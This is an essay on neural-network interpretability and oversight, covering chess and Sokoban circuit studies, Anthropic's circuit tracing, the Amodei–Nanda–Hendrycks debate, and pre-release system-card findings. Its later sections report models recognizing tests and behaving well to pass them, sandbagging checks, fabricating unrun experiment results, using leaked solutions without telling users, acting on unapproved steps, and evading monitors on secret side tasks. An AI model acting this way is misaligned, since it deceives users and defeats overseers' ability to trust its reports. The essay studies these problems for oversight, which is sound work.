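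Interpretability researchers have some advantages over Jonas and Kording, who simulated a chip running only the start of three games. They thought that disabling transistors would have taught them more if the chip had repeated a single operation. Interpretability researchers can choose a neural network's inputs freely and compare how it responds to two that differ in one detail.

### Whether labels make a model readable

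In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that models built from logic or probability seem readable mostly because their parts have names. His example is a small causal diagram in which the season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which can wet the sidewalk and make it slippery. The words make the diagram look easy to understand, but the mathematics doesn't use them. If someone replaced them with random strings, the model would work exactly as before, and a reader would have to find out what each string referred to. Wentworth thinks that finding out what a model's parts refer to is the central problem of interpretability, and that it is the same for a neural network.

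An exact algorithm extracted from a network would have no meaningful labels, like the definition of "grandparent" written with "p" and "p1". Labels can also give false confidence, since someone who sees a variable called "sprinkler" may assume that it tracks sprinklers.

Commenters on the post raised several objections. One argued that a probabilistic model that does a job with 5 unlabeled parts is plainly easier to interpret than a neural network that needs 5,000, though nobody would understand either if they had a trillion and a quadrillion parts. Another objection was that structure helps even without labels. If researchers discovered that a network was carrying out a standard method of probabilistic reasoning on some huge unlabeled diagram, they would count it as great progress, and anyone who builds such a diagram directly has that knowledge from the start. A third commenter thought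 the trouble comes from learning. People can design a small neural network by hand and give every unit a meaning, but nobody makes a useful one that way.

The commenters also disagreed about whether large models can stay readable. One cited the Unity game engine and an epidemic simulator, which are useful and readable although no one understands all of either. People wrote those programs, however, and could divide them into parts they understood. Another commenter doubted that a learned model of the whole world would be similarly readable, since it would need labels for things like a great physicist's hunches about mathematics.

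Matrix operations, the multiplications and additions that make up most of a network's computation, are also arguably comparatively easy to study. Researchers can copy a network, stop it at any layer, read or change any number and run it again, which nobody can do with a brain. On this view, a model of everything people write about would be hard to interpret whatever its parts were, because the subject is complicated. This seems right about access, but the simulated chip offered the same kind of access, so ease of experiment can't be enough for understanding.

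Wentworth is right that knowing a network's structure without knowing what it means leaves the main question unanswered. But his title overstates the case, because having fewer parts and a known method of reasoning would save researchers a lot of work.

### How short a description can be

Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) contrast this with Go, for which nobody knows a short set of rules for playing well. A few rules help in Go, but those left out still matter a great deal. Lillicrap and Kording expect the same of networks that recognize objects, since much of what these networks learn consists of separate facts about the world. For instance, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and nobody could work this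 out from a general principle.

The recipe for making such a network is much shorter, and can take fewer than 100 lines of code. It consists of the network's layout, the measure of error, the learning rule and a pointer to the data. Lillicrap and Kording argue that researchers understand this recipe in a useful sense, because they can change it and build other working systems. They know of no comparable description of the finished network, although they accept that one may be found.

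Knowing the recipe lets people design a system, which is one of the abilities that Speith and colleagues count as understanding. But it helps them very little with the tests of understanding that concern a particular choice. Someone who knows exactly how a Go program learned still can't say why it preferred one move to another, or whether the move was a mistake.

The argument about length applies most clearly to a description of everything a network can do. A single choice may depend on only a few of the network's features, just as the path to one answer in an enormous decision tree can be short. A summary can also leave out a lot and still be useful for a limited purpose, as Lillicrap and Kording accept in the case of eye movements. But it is hard to know whether a summary has left out something that matters.

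### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine in which a neural network guides a Monte Carlo tree search. The network also plays well without search, choosing a move in one pass through its 15 layers. It has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can study what it represents about a given square.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether the network takes later moves into account. The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, there should be some sign of the rook move while it chooses the knight move.

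To find out, the researchers altered a detail of each puzzle so that the network preferred a different move. They then ran the network on the original puzzle but replaced the activations for one square with those from the altered version, a technique called *activation patching*. Replacing the activations for the square where the later move would land, h4 in the example, lowered the probability of the right move by an unusual amount. At one layer, the average effect would reduce a 50 percent probability to 13 percent. Of the 61 squares with no expected role, the one with the largest effect would reduce it only to about 37 percent.

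The team also found a single connection that often carried information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. They cut it by setting one number to zero, out of about 1.5 million of its kind. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this was enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent or less. They also trained a *probe*, a simple program that predicts a fact from a network's activations. It identified the later move correctly in 92 percent of the puzzles, compared with 15 percent when it used activations from an untrained network.

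Together these tests are strong evidence of look-ahead, but only in difficult positions that the researchers picked because look-ahead was likely there. Jenner and colleagues say they don't have a precise description of how the network looks ahead. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found signs that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, but that this varies greatly with the position.

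A chess network's look-ahead can find a winning move that the network then doesn't play. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. Almost half of these puzzles lead to checkmate. To identify the move at each layer, the researchers worked out what the network would choose if the remaining layers added nothing.

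The network still looked ahead on these puzzles. The earlier tests gave similar results, with somewhat smaller effects, but the kind of move that the layers favored had changed. Most of the puzzles call for a sacrifice, and the last layers tend to favor safe moves. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. On a general collection of 10,000 puzzles, the same change added 519 correct solutions and lost 129.

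With the adjustment, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the adjustment may do more than let suppressed solutions through. The researchers don't have an exact account of how the preference for safety works, but they don't need one for their main conclusion, which is that finding a circuit, even one that affects the output, isn't enough to predict what the network will do.

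This problem arises because only part of the network has been read out. A full account would include the last layers, and a reader could in principle use it to predict the network's wrong move. Until researchers have such an account, they may find a correct piece of the algorithm and become more confident in a false prediction. The same study also shows the value of looking inside the network, since the researchers learned what kind of mistake it makes and how to correct many cases.

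### Plans in a box-pushing network

Researchers have a more complete account of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error, and its designers gave it no separate model of the game or planning program. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reported strong evidence that such a network forms a plan and acts on it, but very limited evidence that it searches among different plans.

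In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read from the network, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player will next enter it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. When these directions are drawn as arrows, they form routes, and people can watch the network extend and revise them before it moves.

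The researchers then tried to change the plan. They built 200 levels with a short and a long walking route for the player, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The network normally takes the short route. They added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Adding these patterns in the network's third layer made it solve the level by the long walking route in 98.8 percent of cases and by the long box route in 80.6 percent. Patterns from untrained probes succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 percent of cases, respectively.

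Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read much of the plan without probes. The network stores its activations in grids the size of the board, called *channels*. Some channels correspond to a direction, so a high number on a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will go right. By examining the weights between the channels, the researchers pieced together how the network builds a route:

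1. It marks a few first steps next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends these marks square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. At a wall or other obstacle it produces negative numbers, which spread back along the route and erase it.
4. If two routes compete for the same box, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

This account let the researchers predict the effects of changes. According to the account, the network tends to choose short routes because they usually connect a box to a target first, not because it measures their length. The researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two routes. They also reasoned that strengthening the weights for step 2 would help it hold longer routes together. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but after they multiplied those weights by 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 level.

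These results come much closer to passing the what-if test than the discovery of look-ahead did. They are also the best evidence against a pessimistic reading of the argument from complete success, because the researchers analyzed a learned algorithm and found something people can follow. Other researchers can check the result too, since the main patterns reappeared in four more networks trained separately.

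The account is still partial. Of 96 channels, 21 have no label because the researchers couldn't see a pattern in them. Erasing the stored contents of the 37 channels that aren't part of the plan lowered the share of levels solved by 10.5 percent, so those channels also do something useful. Erasing 37 plan channels lowered it by 41.3 percent. Sokoban may also be a favorable case, because the network's channels have the same layout as the board and "push the box right" is already a concept that players use. Even a reader who knows all four steps would have to work through them to learn which route the network will choose on a crowded board.

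### One prompt at a time

Language models are much larger, and researchers have mostly explained their answers one at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then used them to arrive at Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer changed to Sacramento, as they had predicted.

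"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that its tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that each of these explanations holds only for its own prompt, whereas an analysis of the weights, like theirs, applies to every input. Someone who has seen the Texas circuit therefore has reason to expect similar steps in a question about Chicago, but would need to test that prediction.

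Researchers also need names for the parts of a language model. Some *neurons*, or units, respond to one recognizable concept, which makes them easier to label. But researchers have usually assumed that most neurons mix unrelated concepts, so they extract features that are spread across many neurons.

Reliable names for neurons or features would remove part of the difficulty Wentworth described, but researchers would still have to explain how thousands of labeled parts combine to produce an answer. One participant asked where the percentages in Tug of War came from, even though everything in a Tug of War state had a label.

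Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to be a read-out that needs no labels. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), Siddhant Bhambri, Upasana Biswas and Subbarao Kambhampati trained smaller models on four kinds of reasoning text and asked 100 people to rate how easy each kind was to interpret. The original reasoning of DeepSeek R1 was the most useful for training, but people rated it the least interpretable of the four, which included summaries and explanations of the same reasoning. The ratings show that a record in ordinary English can be hard to follow, though they measure felt understanding and not what readers could have predicted. Whether the English matches the computation that produced the answer is a separate question.

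### Concepts that grandmasters could learn

Interpretability researchers can reply that they are looking for concepts, not trying to give people an exact list of steps. Berliner and Day also wanted concepts from Thompson's table. A concept that people can use might bring part of a network's knowledge within Michie's human window, even if the complete algorithm stays outside it.

Chess networks contain some familiar concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that probes could read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned only by playing against itself. But a network's best play may depend on unfamiliar ones. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify concepts such as control of the center with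 up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. The deeper layers might still use these concepts in a form that the tests missed.

AlphaZero has also supplied concepts that were new to experts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its activations for patterns without deciding beforehand what they should mean. They kept those that seemed both new to human chess and teachable, and used them to select example positions for four grandmasters. The grandmasters first tried to find the best moves, then studied AlphaZero's choices, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. In the 2023 version of the study, Schut and colleagues report that the grandmasters' scores rose by 42, 25, 16 and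 6 percentage points.

With only four players, the study can't separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of practice with this kind of position. But all four improved on positions they had not seen before, which tests prediction and not just satisfaction. Like Roycroft, they learned from moves without any explanation in words, but a program had already grouped the positions they saw by a pattern in the network. If the gains hold up in larger studies, that grouping can partly substitute for an explanation.

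A player can learn from such examples without being able to say what the moves have in common, so the scores don't show whether the grandmasters could have named the concepts. They also don't show whether the grandmasters could recognize a position where AlphaZero's own move was a mistake. Someone who has learned only to choose as AlphaZero does would repeat the mistake.

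## Which kinds of oversight need understanding and which do not

In the 1970s the Dutch steel company Hoogovens used a computer to control a hot-strip mill, which turns slabs of hot steel into thin sheet by passing them through a series of rollers. Halving the steel's thickness makes it come out about twice as fast, so each set of rollers has to run faster than the one before, and wrong speeds can cause an extremely expensive stoppage. Operators had previously controlled the speeds. The computer's performance disappointed the company, so it kept the operators on as supervisors who could override the program if they suspected a fault.

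According to van Emden and Vellino, who retell the case from a 1977 *New Scientist* article, the operators couldn't make sense of what the line did under computer control. At first they tended to intervene when the program was working as intended. Then they learned to leave it alone, and failed to intervene when they should have.

Both mistakes probably happened because the operators couldn't tell faults from good decisions that looked odd. The account gives no figures, but suppose the line did something odd 100 times a month, and 5 of those were faults. Overriding the program every time would catch the 5 faults but spoil 95 good decisions, while never overriding it would miss all 5 faults. Changing how much the operators trust the program would only trade one kind of mistake for the other.

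The operators needed to pick out the faults, but they may not have needed to understand the program. An alarm that reliably sounded for those 5 cases would have been enough, even if the operators still had no idea how the computer chose its speeds. So the premise that oversight needs understanding is too broad, and has to be tested separately for each task.

### Five tasks and their substitutes

| Task | What someone has to understand | What could replace that understanding |
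|---|---|---|
| Noticing a known warning sign | What the sign means | A trained detector |
| Finding a faulty step | What the step describes and a rule it must obey | A script that checks every step |
| Predicting behavior in new situations | What the choice depends on | A proved property, or a trial run |
| Approving a single surprising choice | Why it is better than the obvious choice | A certificate, or a second program's answer |
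| Ruling out a hidden problem | Everything that could cause the problem | A proof, or limits that make the problem harmless |

Another AI that reads the internals and reports on them could in principle help with any of the five, but then people have to know whether to believe its reports.

Watching for **warning signs** takes the least understanding. Whoever builds the alarm has to know what the sign means, but the people who respond to it don't. In a neural network the alarm can be a probe, like the one that identified a later chess move. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the careers organization 80,000 Hours in 2025 that probes are "really boring" but work.

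An alarm covers only problems that someone thought of in advance, and when those problems are rare, most of its warnings can be false. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one language model, reports that the model worked around safety restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of the responses Anthropic monitored during internal use. Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of such responses and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. In a million responses, it would flag at most 99 bad ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so at most about one alarm in a hundred would be real. Someone would then have to judge each alarm, which is the task the mill operators couldn't do.

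**Finding a faulty step** takes local knowledge. The researchers who saw a damaged base recover in Tug of War needed to know only one rule of the game to recognize the error, and a script could then search for others like it. A script can't replace understanding when nobody knows what the numbers in a step refer to.

**Predicting behavior** usually requires knowing what a choice depends on, but a proof can support a weaker prediction that is good enough. If the road planner's estimates are never too high, it will find the shortest route on any map, including new ones. An overseer who trusts the proof can rely on that without knowing which route the planner will choose. A trial run also works, since the planner is the best available predictor of its own choices. But people learn little from trial runs of a system that behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

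The road planner's surprising choice was easy to approve because four numbers on the map proved that no route was cheaper. When Deep Blue's bishop move aroused suspicion, a second chess program eventually ranked the same move first, which was useful evidence. Such checks can substitute for understanding only when there is an exact standard of what counts as better, or at least a second system that someone has reason to trust. Many decisions have neither, so the overseer needs a reason that a person can assess, and reading more may not supply one. In one of the experiments on robot rules, people tended to approve faulty rules that they had read in full.

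**Ruling out a hidden problem** is the hardest task because it requires a claim about everything the system might do. Anthropic's checks for *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities, illustrate what sampling can show. The company randomly sampled 500 transcripts from tests on chemical and biological weapons and 300 from tests of hacking ability. A grading model gave none of them more than 1 out of 10 for sandbagging.

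If the true rate of sandbagging is p, the chance that n random transcripts contain no case is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. So 500 clean transcripts are good evidence that the rate is below about 0.6 percent, and 300 are good evidence that it is below about 1 percent. Both figures depend on the grader recognizing any sandbagging in the transcripts. They also don't rule out a problem that appears only in situations the tests didn't include.

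Limits on what a program can do can sometimes make it tolerable not to understand its choices. For example, a program with no network connection can't send data to anyone, whatever it has learned to do. Relying on this limit doesn't require understanding the program's reasoning, but someone still has to understand the limit itself and check that it holds.

### Could reading a network rule a problem out?

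In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that developers can't predict harmful behavior well, and so struggle to rule it out, because they don't understand how their models work inside. He considers testing a poor substitute for that understanding when the suspected behavior is deception, and compares it to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. He adds that developers can currently discover *jailbreaks*, which are tricks that get a model to give forbidden help, only by trying them. If developers could see inside the model, he argues, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically.

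His goal is an "MRI for AI", a checkup that would very likely find a wide range of problems. He expected this to take five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

Researchers had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, which would mean they had found 3 percent at most. He also asked what people would do with a complete list of concepts and circuits, and admitted that there is a gap between having one and reducing any risk.

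Part of Amodei's answer is an exercise in which one team gave a model a fault and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, and some of those made good use of interpretability tools. This is evidence that looking inside a model can help, although Amodei doesn't separate what the tools contributed from what the teams could have learned by questioning the model. The teams also knew that the model had a fault.

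Nanda once found the argument from deception convincing, but in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) he objects that it holds a model's outputs and readings of its internals to different standards, when both can mislead. Interpretability tools miss things, and nobody has a known correct answer to check them against, so nobody can tell how much they miss. Much of a network's behavior may come from a long tail of special cases and half-learned rules. A capable system might also learn to compute in ways that the tools can't read.

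These difficulties matter most for ruling something out. Researchers learn something if they find a circuit for deception, but they can't conclude that a model has none just because they didn't find one, since they may have missed it. Nanda asks, "How much of the model do you need to understand?" and doubts that any achievable percentage would be enough.

One reader suggested a way around this. If researchers understood 99.9 percent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception hidden there. Nanda answered that parts which make sense separately may do something unexpected together, and that an explanation can include details nobody has examined. Another commenter knew of no explanation that accounted for more than 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny part of a model it addressed, so the suggestion was far from practical in 2025.

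Nanda still wants researchers to pursue interpretability as one safeguard among several, because a weak check is useful if it fails on different cases from the others. Suppose each of two checks misses 20 percent of bad actions. If their misses are independent, only 4 percent get past both, but if they miss the same actions, 20 percent do and the second check adds nothing. This is a good reason to check a model's internals even when that is no more reliable than checking its behavior, provided that somebody has measured how much the misses overlap.

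Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott are more dismissive. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they compare large networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking molecules. A leading model takes up terabytes, while an explanation people can keep in mind might take a kilobyte, about a billion times less. They argue that if such a short description were possible, the model itself could probably be far smaller. A summary also has to leave out exceptions, which are often the dangerous cases.

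This argument is strong against a short account of everything a model does, but weaker against an account of one thing. The answer to "does this model recognize tests?" can be right even if it leaves out nearly all of the terabytes. Large reductions are also sometimes possible, as Shapiro's readable rules for two chess endings showed.

Their evidence that past methods gave people a false sense of understanding is harder to answer. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision, and many of them look convincing. But a 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values, so they could hardly have shown what the network had learned. Other researchers found a pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron of the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they tried a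 different set of sentences.

Hendrycks and Hiscott still want to use a model's internals. They favor *representation engineering*, which finds patterns of activity spread over many neurons and strengthens or weakens them without explaining how the network produces them. They have a stake in this method, since they report having used it to make models more honest and harder to attack. They disagree with Amodei mainly about whether developers need to know the mechanism. Developers can often notice a warning sign without knowing the mechanism behind it, but a pattern with no known cause is a much weaker guide to what a model will do in an unfamiliar case, because nobody can say when the pattern will stop holding.

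Researchers disagree less about what remains unsolved. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into splitting a network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking that the description is right. It treats all three as unsolved. Its co-authors include Nanda and researchers at Anthropic, so people who disagree about how far to rely on the research agree on this list. Checking the description matters most for oversight. The description of the BERT neuron fitted the sentences it came from, and only new sentences showed that it was wrong.

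### What developers found inside models before release

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behavior, which goes against what developers and users want. The rate of misaligned behavior had unexpectedly fallen to 0 percent. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, explains that the model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well to pass them.

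Anthropic's researchers looked for a pattern of activations that went with recognizing a test by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for a contrasting prompt. Suppose a prompt that looks like a test produces the activations (3, 1), and one that looks like ordinary use produces (1, 1). The difference, (2, 0), is called a *steering vector*. If the model later produces (4, 5) during a test, subtracting the vector gives (2, 5), and the model continues with a weaker signal that this is a test. Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

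With the vector subtracted, the model misbehaved in about 8 percent of cases. The researchers still understood the model very incompletely, but they had learned that they couldn't rely on the score of zero, which mattered for the model's release.

The true rate was still unknown. It could be higher than the measured rate, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's recognition of tests. It could also be lower, because changing a network's activations can disrupt other things and cause bad behavior that wouldn't otherwise occur. Google DeepMind calls separating the effect of reduced test recognition from these side effects a core difficulty. One check would be to subtract unrelated vectors of the same size and see whether the rate also rises.

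Anthropic continued this approach with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how the company looked in the activations for signs that the model had recognized a test without saying so, then suppressed those signs to see whether the model's behavior changed.

The system card for Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, describes a wider search. The search used a *natural language autoencoder*, a program that describes in English a model's activations at one point in a text. A Claude model read transcripts with the help of these descriptions and looked for places where the internals of the model under study differed from what it had written. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

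In one session, Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game, produced two versions, and told the user that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". There had been no runs, because the model could not execute code. The descriptions of its activations at the quoted words included "never actually ran it in the session" and "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary".

Anyone who checked which tools were available could have found that the claim was false. The internal evidence adds a reason to think that the model wasn't simply confused. That distinction matters to developers because they may be able to fix confusion by giving the model better information about its tools, while fabrication may call for a change in what training rewards.

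In another case, the model spent many simulated months talking to someone who had become dependent on it. It behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the person and suggesting that they turn to friends and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned grading, but descriptions of the model's activations included phrases such as "reward-model scoring example" for the conversation. If those descriptions were accurate, the good behavior is weaker evidence about how the model would treat a real person. It is still some evidence, since the model may well behave the same way with a real person as in a test.

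Other groups of findings included cases where the model left out a caveat it represented as important, and cases where it took a consequential step while representing the user as having approved it when the user hadn't. Anthropic judged that none of the findings pointed to a significant misalignment problem and that they resembled what it had seen in earlier models.

The method limits how much that judgment can settle. Monitoring had already flagged most of the transcripts, so the findings don't show how common any of these patterns are, and a problem that left no outward trace would probably not have entered the sample. All the activations came from an early version of the model, not the one Anthropic released. According to the card, a sufficiently clever model could also fool the assessment by hiding its intentions or abilities.

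In the same card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents involving models in cybersecurity tests rather than anything it found in the activations. Some of the most striking results on honesty also came from observing the model's behavior, without looking inside it. When Anthropic gave the model programming tasks and left the solutions in the files, the model used a leaked solution without telling the user 70.1 percent of the time.

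Behavior may become harder to rely on, though. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. It is also a reason to want evidence that the model controls less easily.

### Who checks the explainer?

AI carried out three steps between the activations of Mythos 5.1 and the human review of the results: description, investigation and sorting. An error in any of these steps could reach the reviewers as a fluent English sentence. If they ask another AI to check that sentence, they need a reason to trust that AI, and using a third AI to check the second raises the same problem.

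An autoencoder compresses its input, in this case activations, and then tries to rebuild it from the compressed version, which here is a piece of text. A good reconstruction would show that the text carries information about the activations, but not that it means what an English reader takes it to mean. The part that writes the text and the part that rebuilds the activations could come to use "Vienna" for a pattern that has nothing to do with the city. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post critical of Nanda's approach, makes the related complaint that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a particular explanation, and that the program writing the explanations can make up the thoughts people are trying to monitor.

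Adding more AI reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Anthropic tested whether Claude is more lenient toward transcripts of bad behavior when told that Claude wrote them. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient by about 0.1 points on a ten-point scale. This bias is far too small to hide a serious problem, but the test wouldn't reveal a shared blind spot, because the reviewer would miss the same problem whether or not it was told that Claude wrote the transcript.

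The regress stops wherever people can check a report without trusting whatever wrote it. They can fully check a planner's certificate this way. Nobody has an equally complete check for an English description of a network, but partial checks exist.

- **Outside facts.** The statement that Mythos 5.1 never ran its simulation agrees with the list of tools it had. Each confirmed statement is a reason to take the program's other statements more seriously, though claims about motives rarely have an outside fact to match.
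- **Planted problems.** Researchers can train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether the explainer finds it. They should include models with nothing planted, since an explainer that always reports a hidden goal would otherwise get a perfect score. A planted goal may also be easier to find than one that develops in ordinary training.
- **Predictions.** In some transcripts, the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, while the readings suggested that it had settled on the action beforehand. If so, rewriting the reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion should often leave the action unchanged. Anyone can run that test and count the results.

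Predictions are the most useful of these because they don't require anyone to settle what "really" goes on in the network. They can also help persuade people to act. A commenter on Nanda's post doubted that signs of deception in a model's activations would be enough to convince colleagues to delay a release. A description that leads to a repeatable demonstration of bad behavior is more likely to convince them.

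As a last resort, people can plan for the explainer to be wrong. Much of the research on *AI control* assumes that developers can't tell what a model intends, and relies instead on showing that it is unable to do certain kinds of damage. Outsiders can test a model's abilities more directly than its intentions. But showing that a model can't do such damage gets harder as models become more capable and companies give them more access.

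### Understanding enough for one question

Optimists reply that overseers seldom need to understand a whole system, only to answer a particular question about it, and partial understanding may be enough for that. Nanda's team now organizes its research on this principle. It has given up trying to reverse-engineer complete networks because progress was disappointing, and it judges methods by whether they solve a defined task, such as finding a planted goal or predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behavior.

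The Sonnet 4.5 case supports this view. A steering vector from a single pair of prompts worked, and sparse autoencoders, an elaborate method for extracting features that the field had spent years on, worked no better. The team had also expected detectors built from those more interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. So a method that gives people a more detailed picture of a network can be no better for overseeing it, and people can find this out only by testing the method on the task itself.

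Such tests can make a detector look better than it is. A lie detector that recognizes only models that openly plan to lie would do very well on a collection of such cases and fail on a model that deceives more subtly. Google DeepMind gives this example and recommends that researchers keep looking for ways in which the test task differs from the real one. To do that, researchers still need to understand a little about how the detector works and what it might miss.

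The approach also depends on somebody asking the right question. Anthropic's researchers were suspicious of a score of zero and had a specific explanation to test. If the model's behavior had slipped only slightly in an area nobody was watching, nobody would have known to ask about it. Methods that search without a fixed question, like the one Anthropic used on Mythos 5.1, can suggest what to ask, and Nanda's team thinks sparse autoencoders are still useful for this.

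The rolling mill would have been a good place to try partial understanding. If a strip keeps the same width, its thickness multiplied by its speed must be the same after every set of rollers, or steel piles up or stretches between them. A strip 20 millimeters thick moving at 2 meters per second gives 40, and so does one 10 millimeters thick moving at 4. If the product is 40 after one set of rollers but 35 after the next, more steel is arriving at the second set than leaving it. With a display of both products, an operator could have accepted a strange speed change that kept them equal and stopped one that didn't, without following anything else the computer did. The display would not have warned anyone that the slab was too cold.
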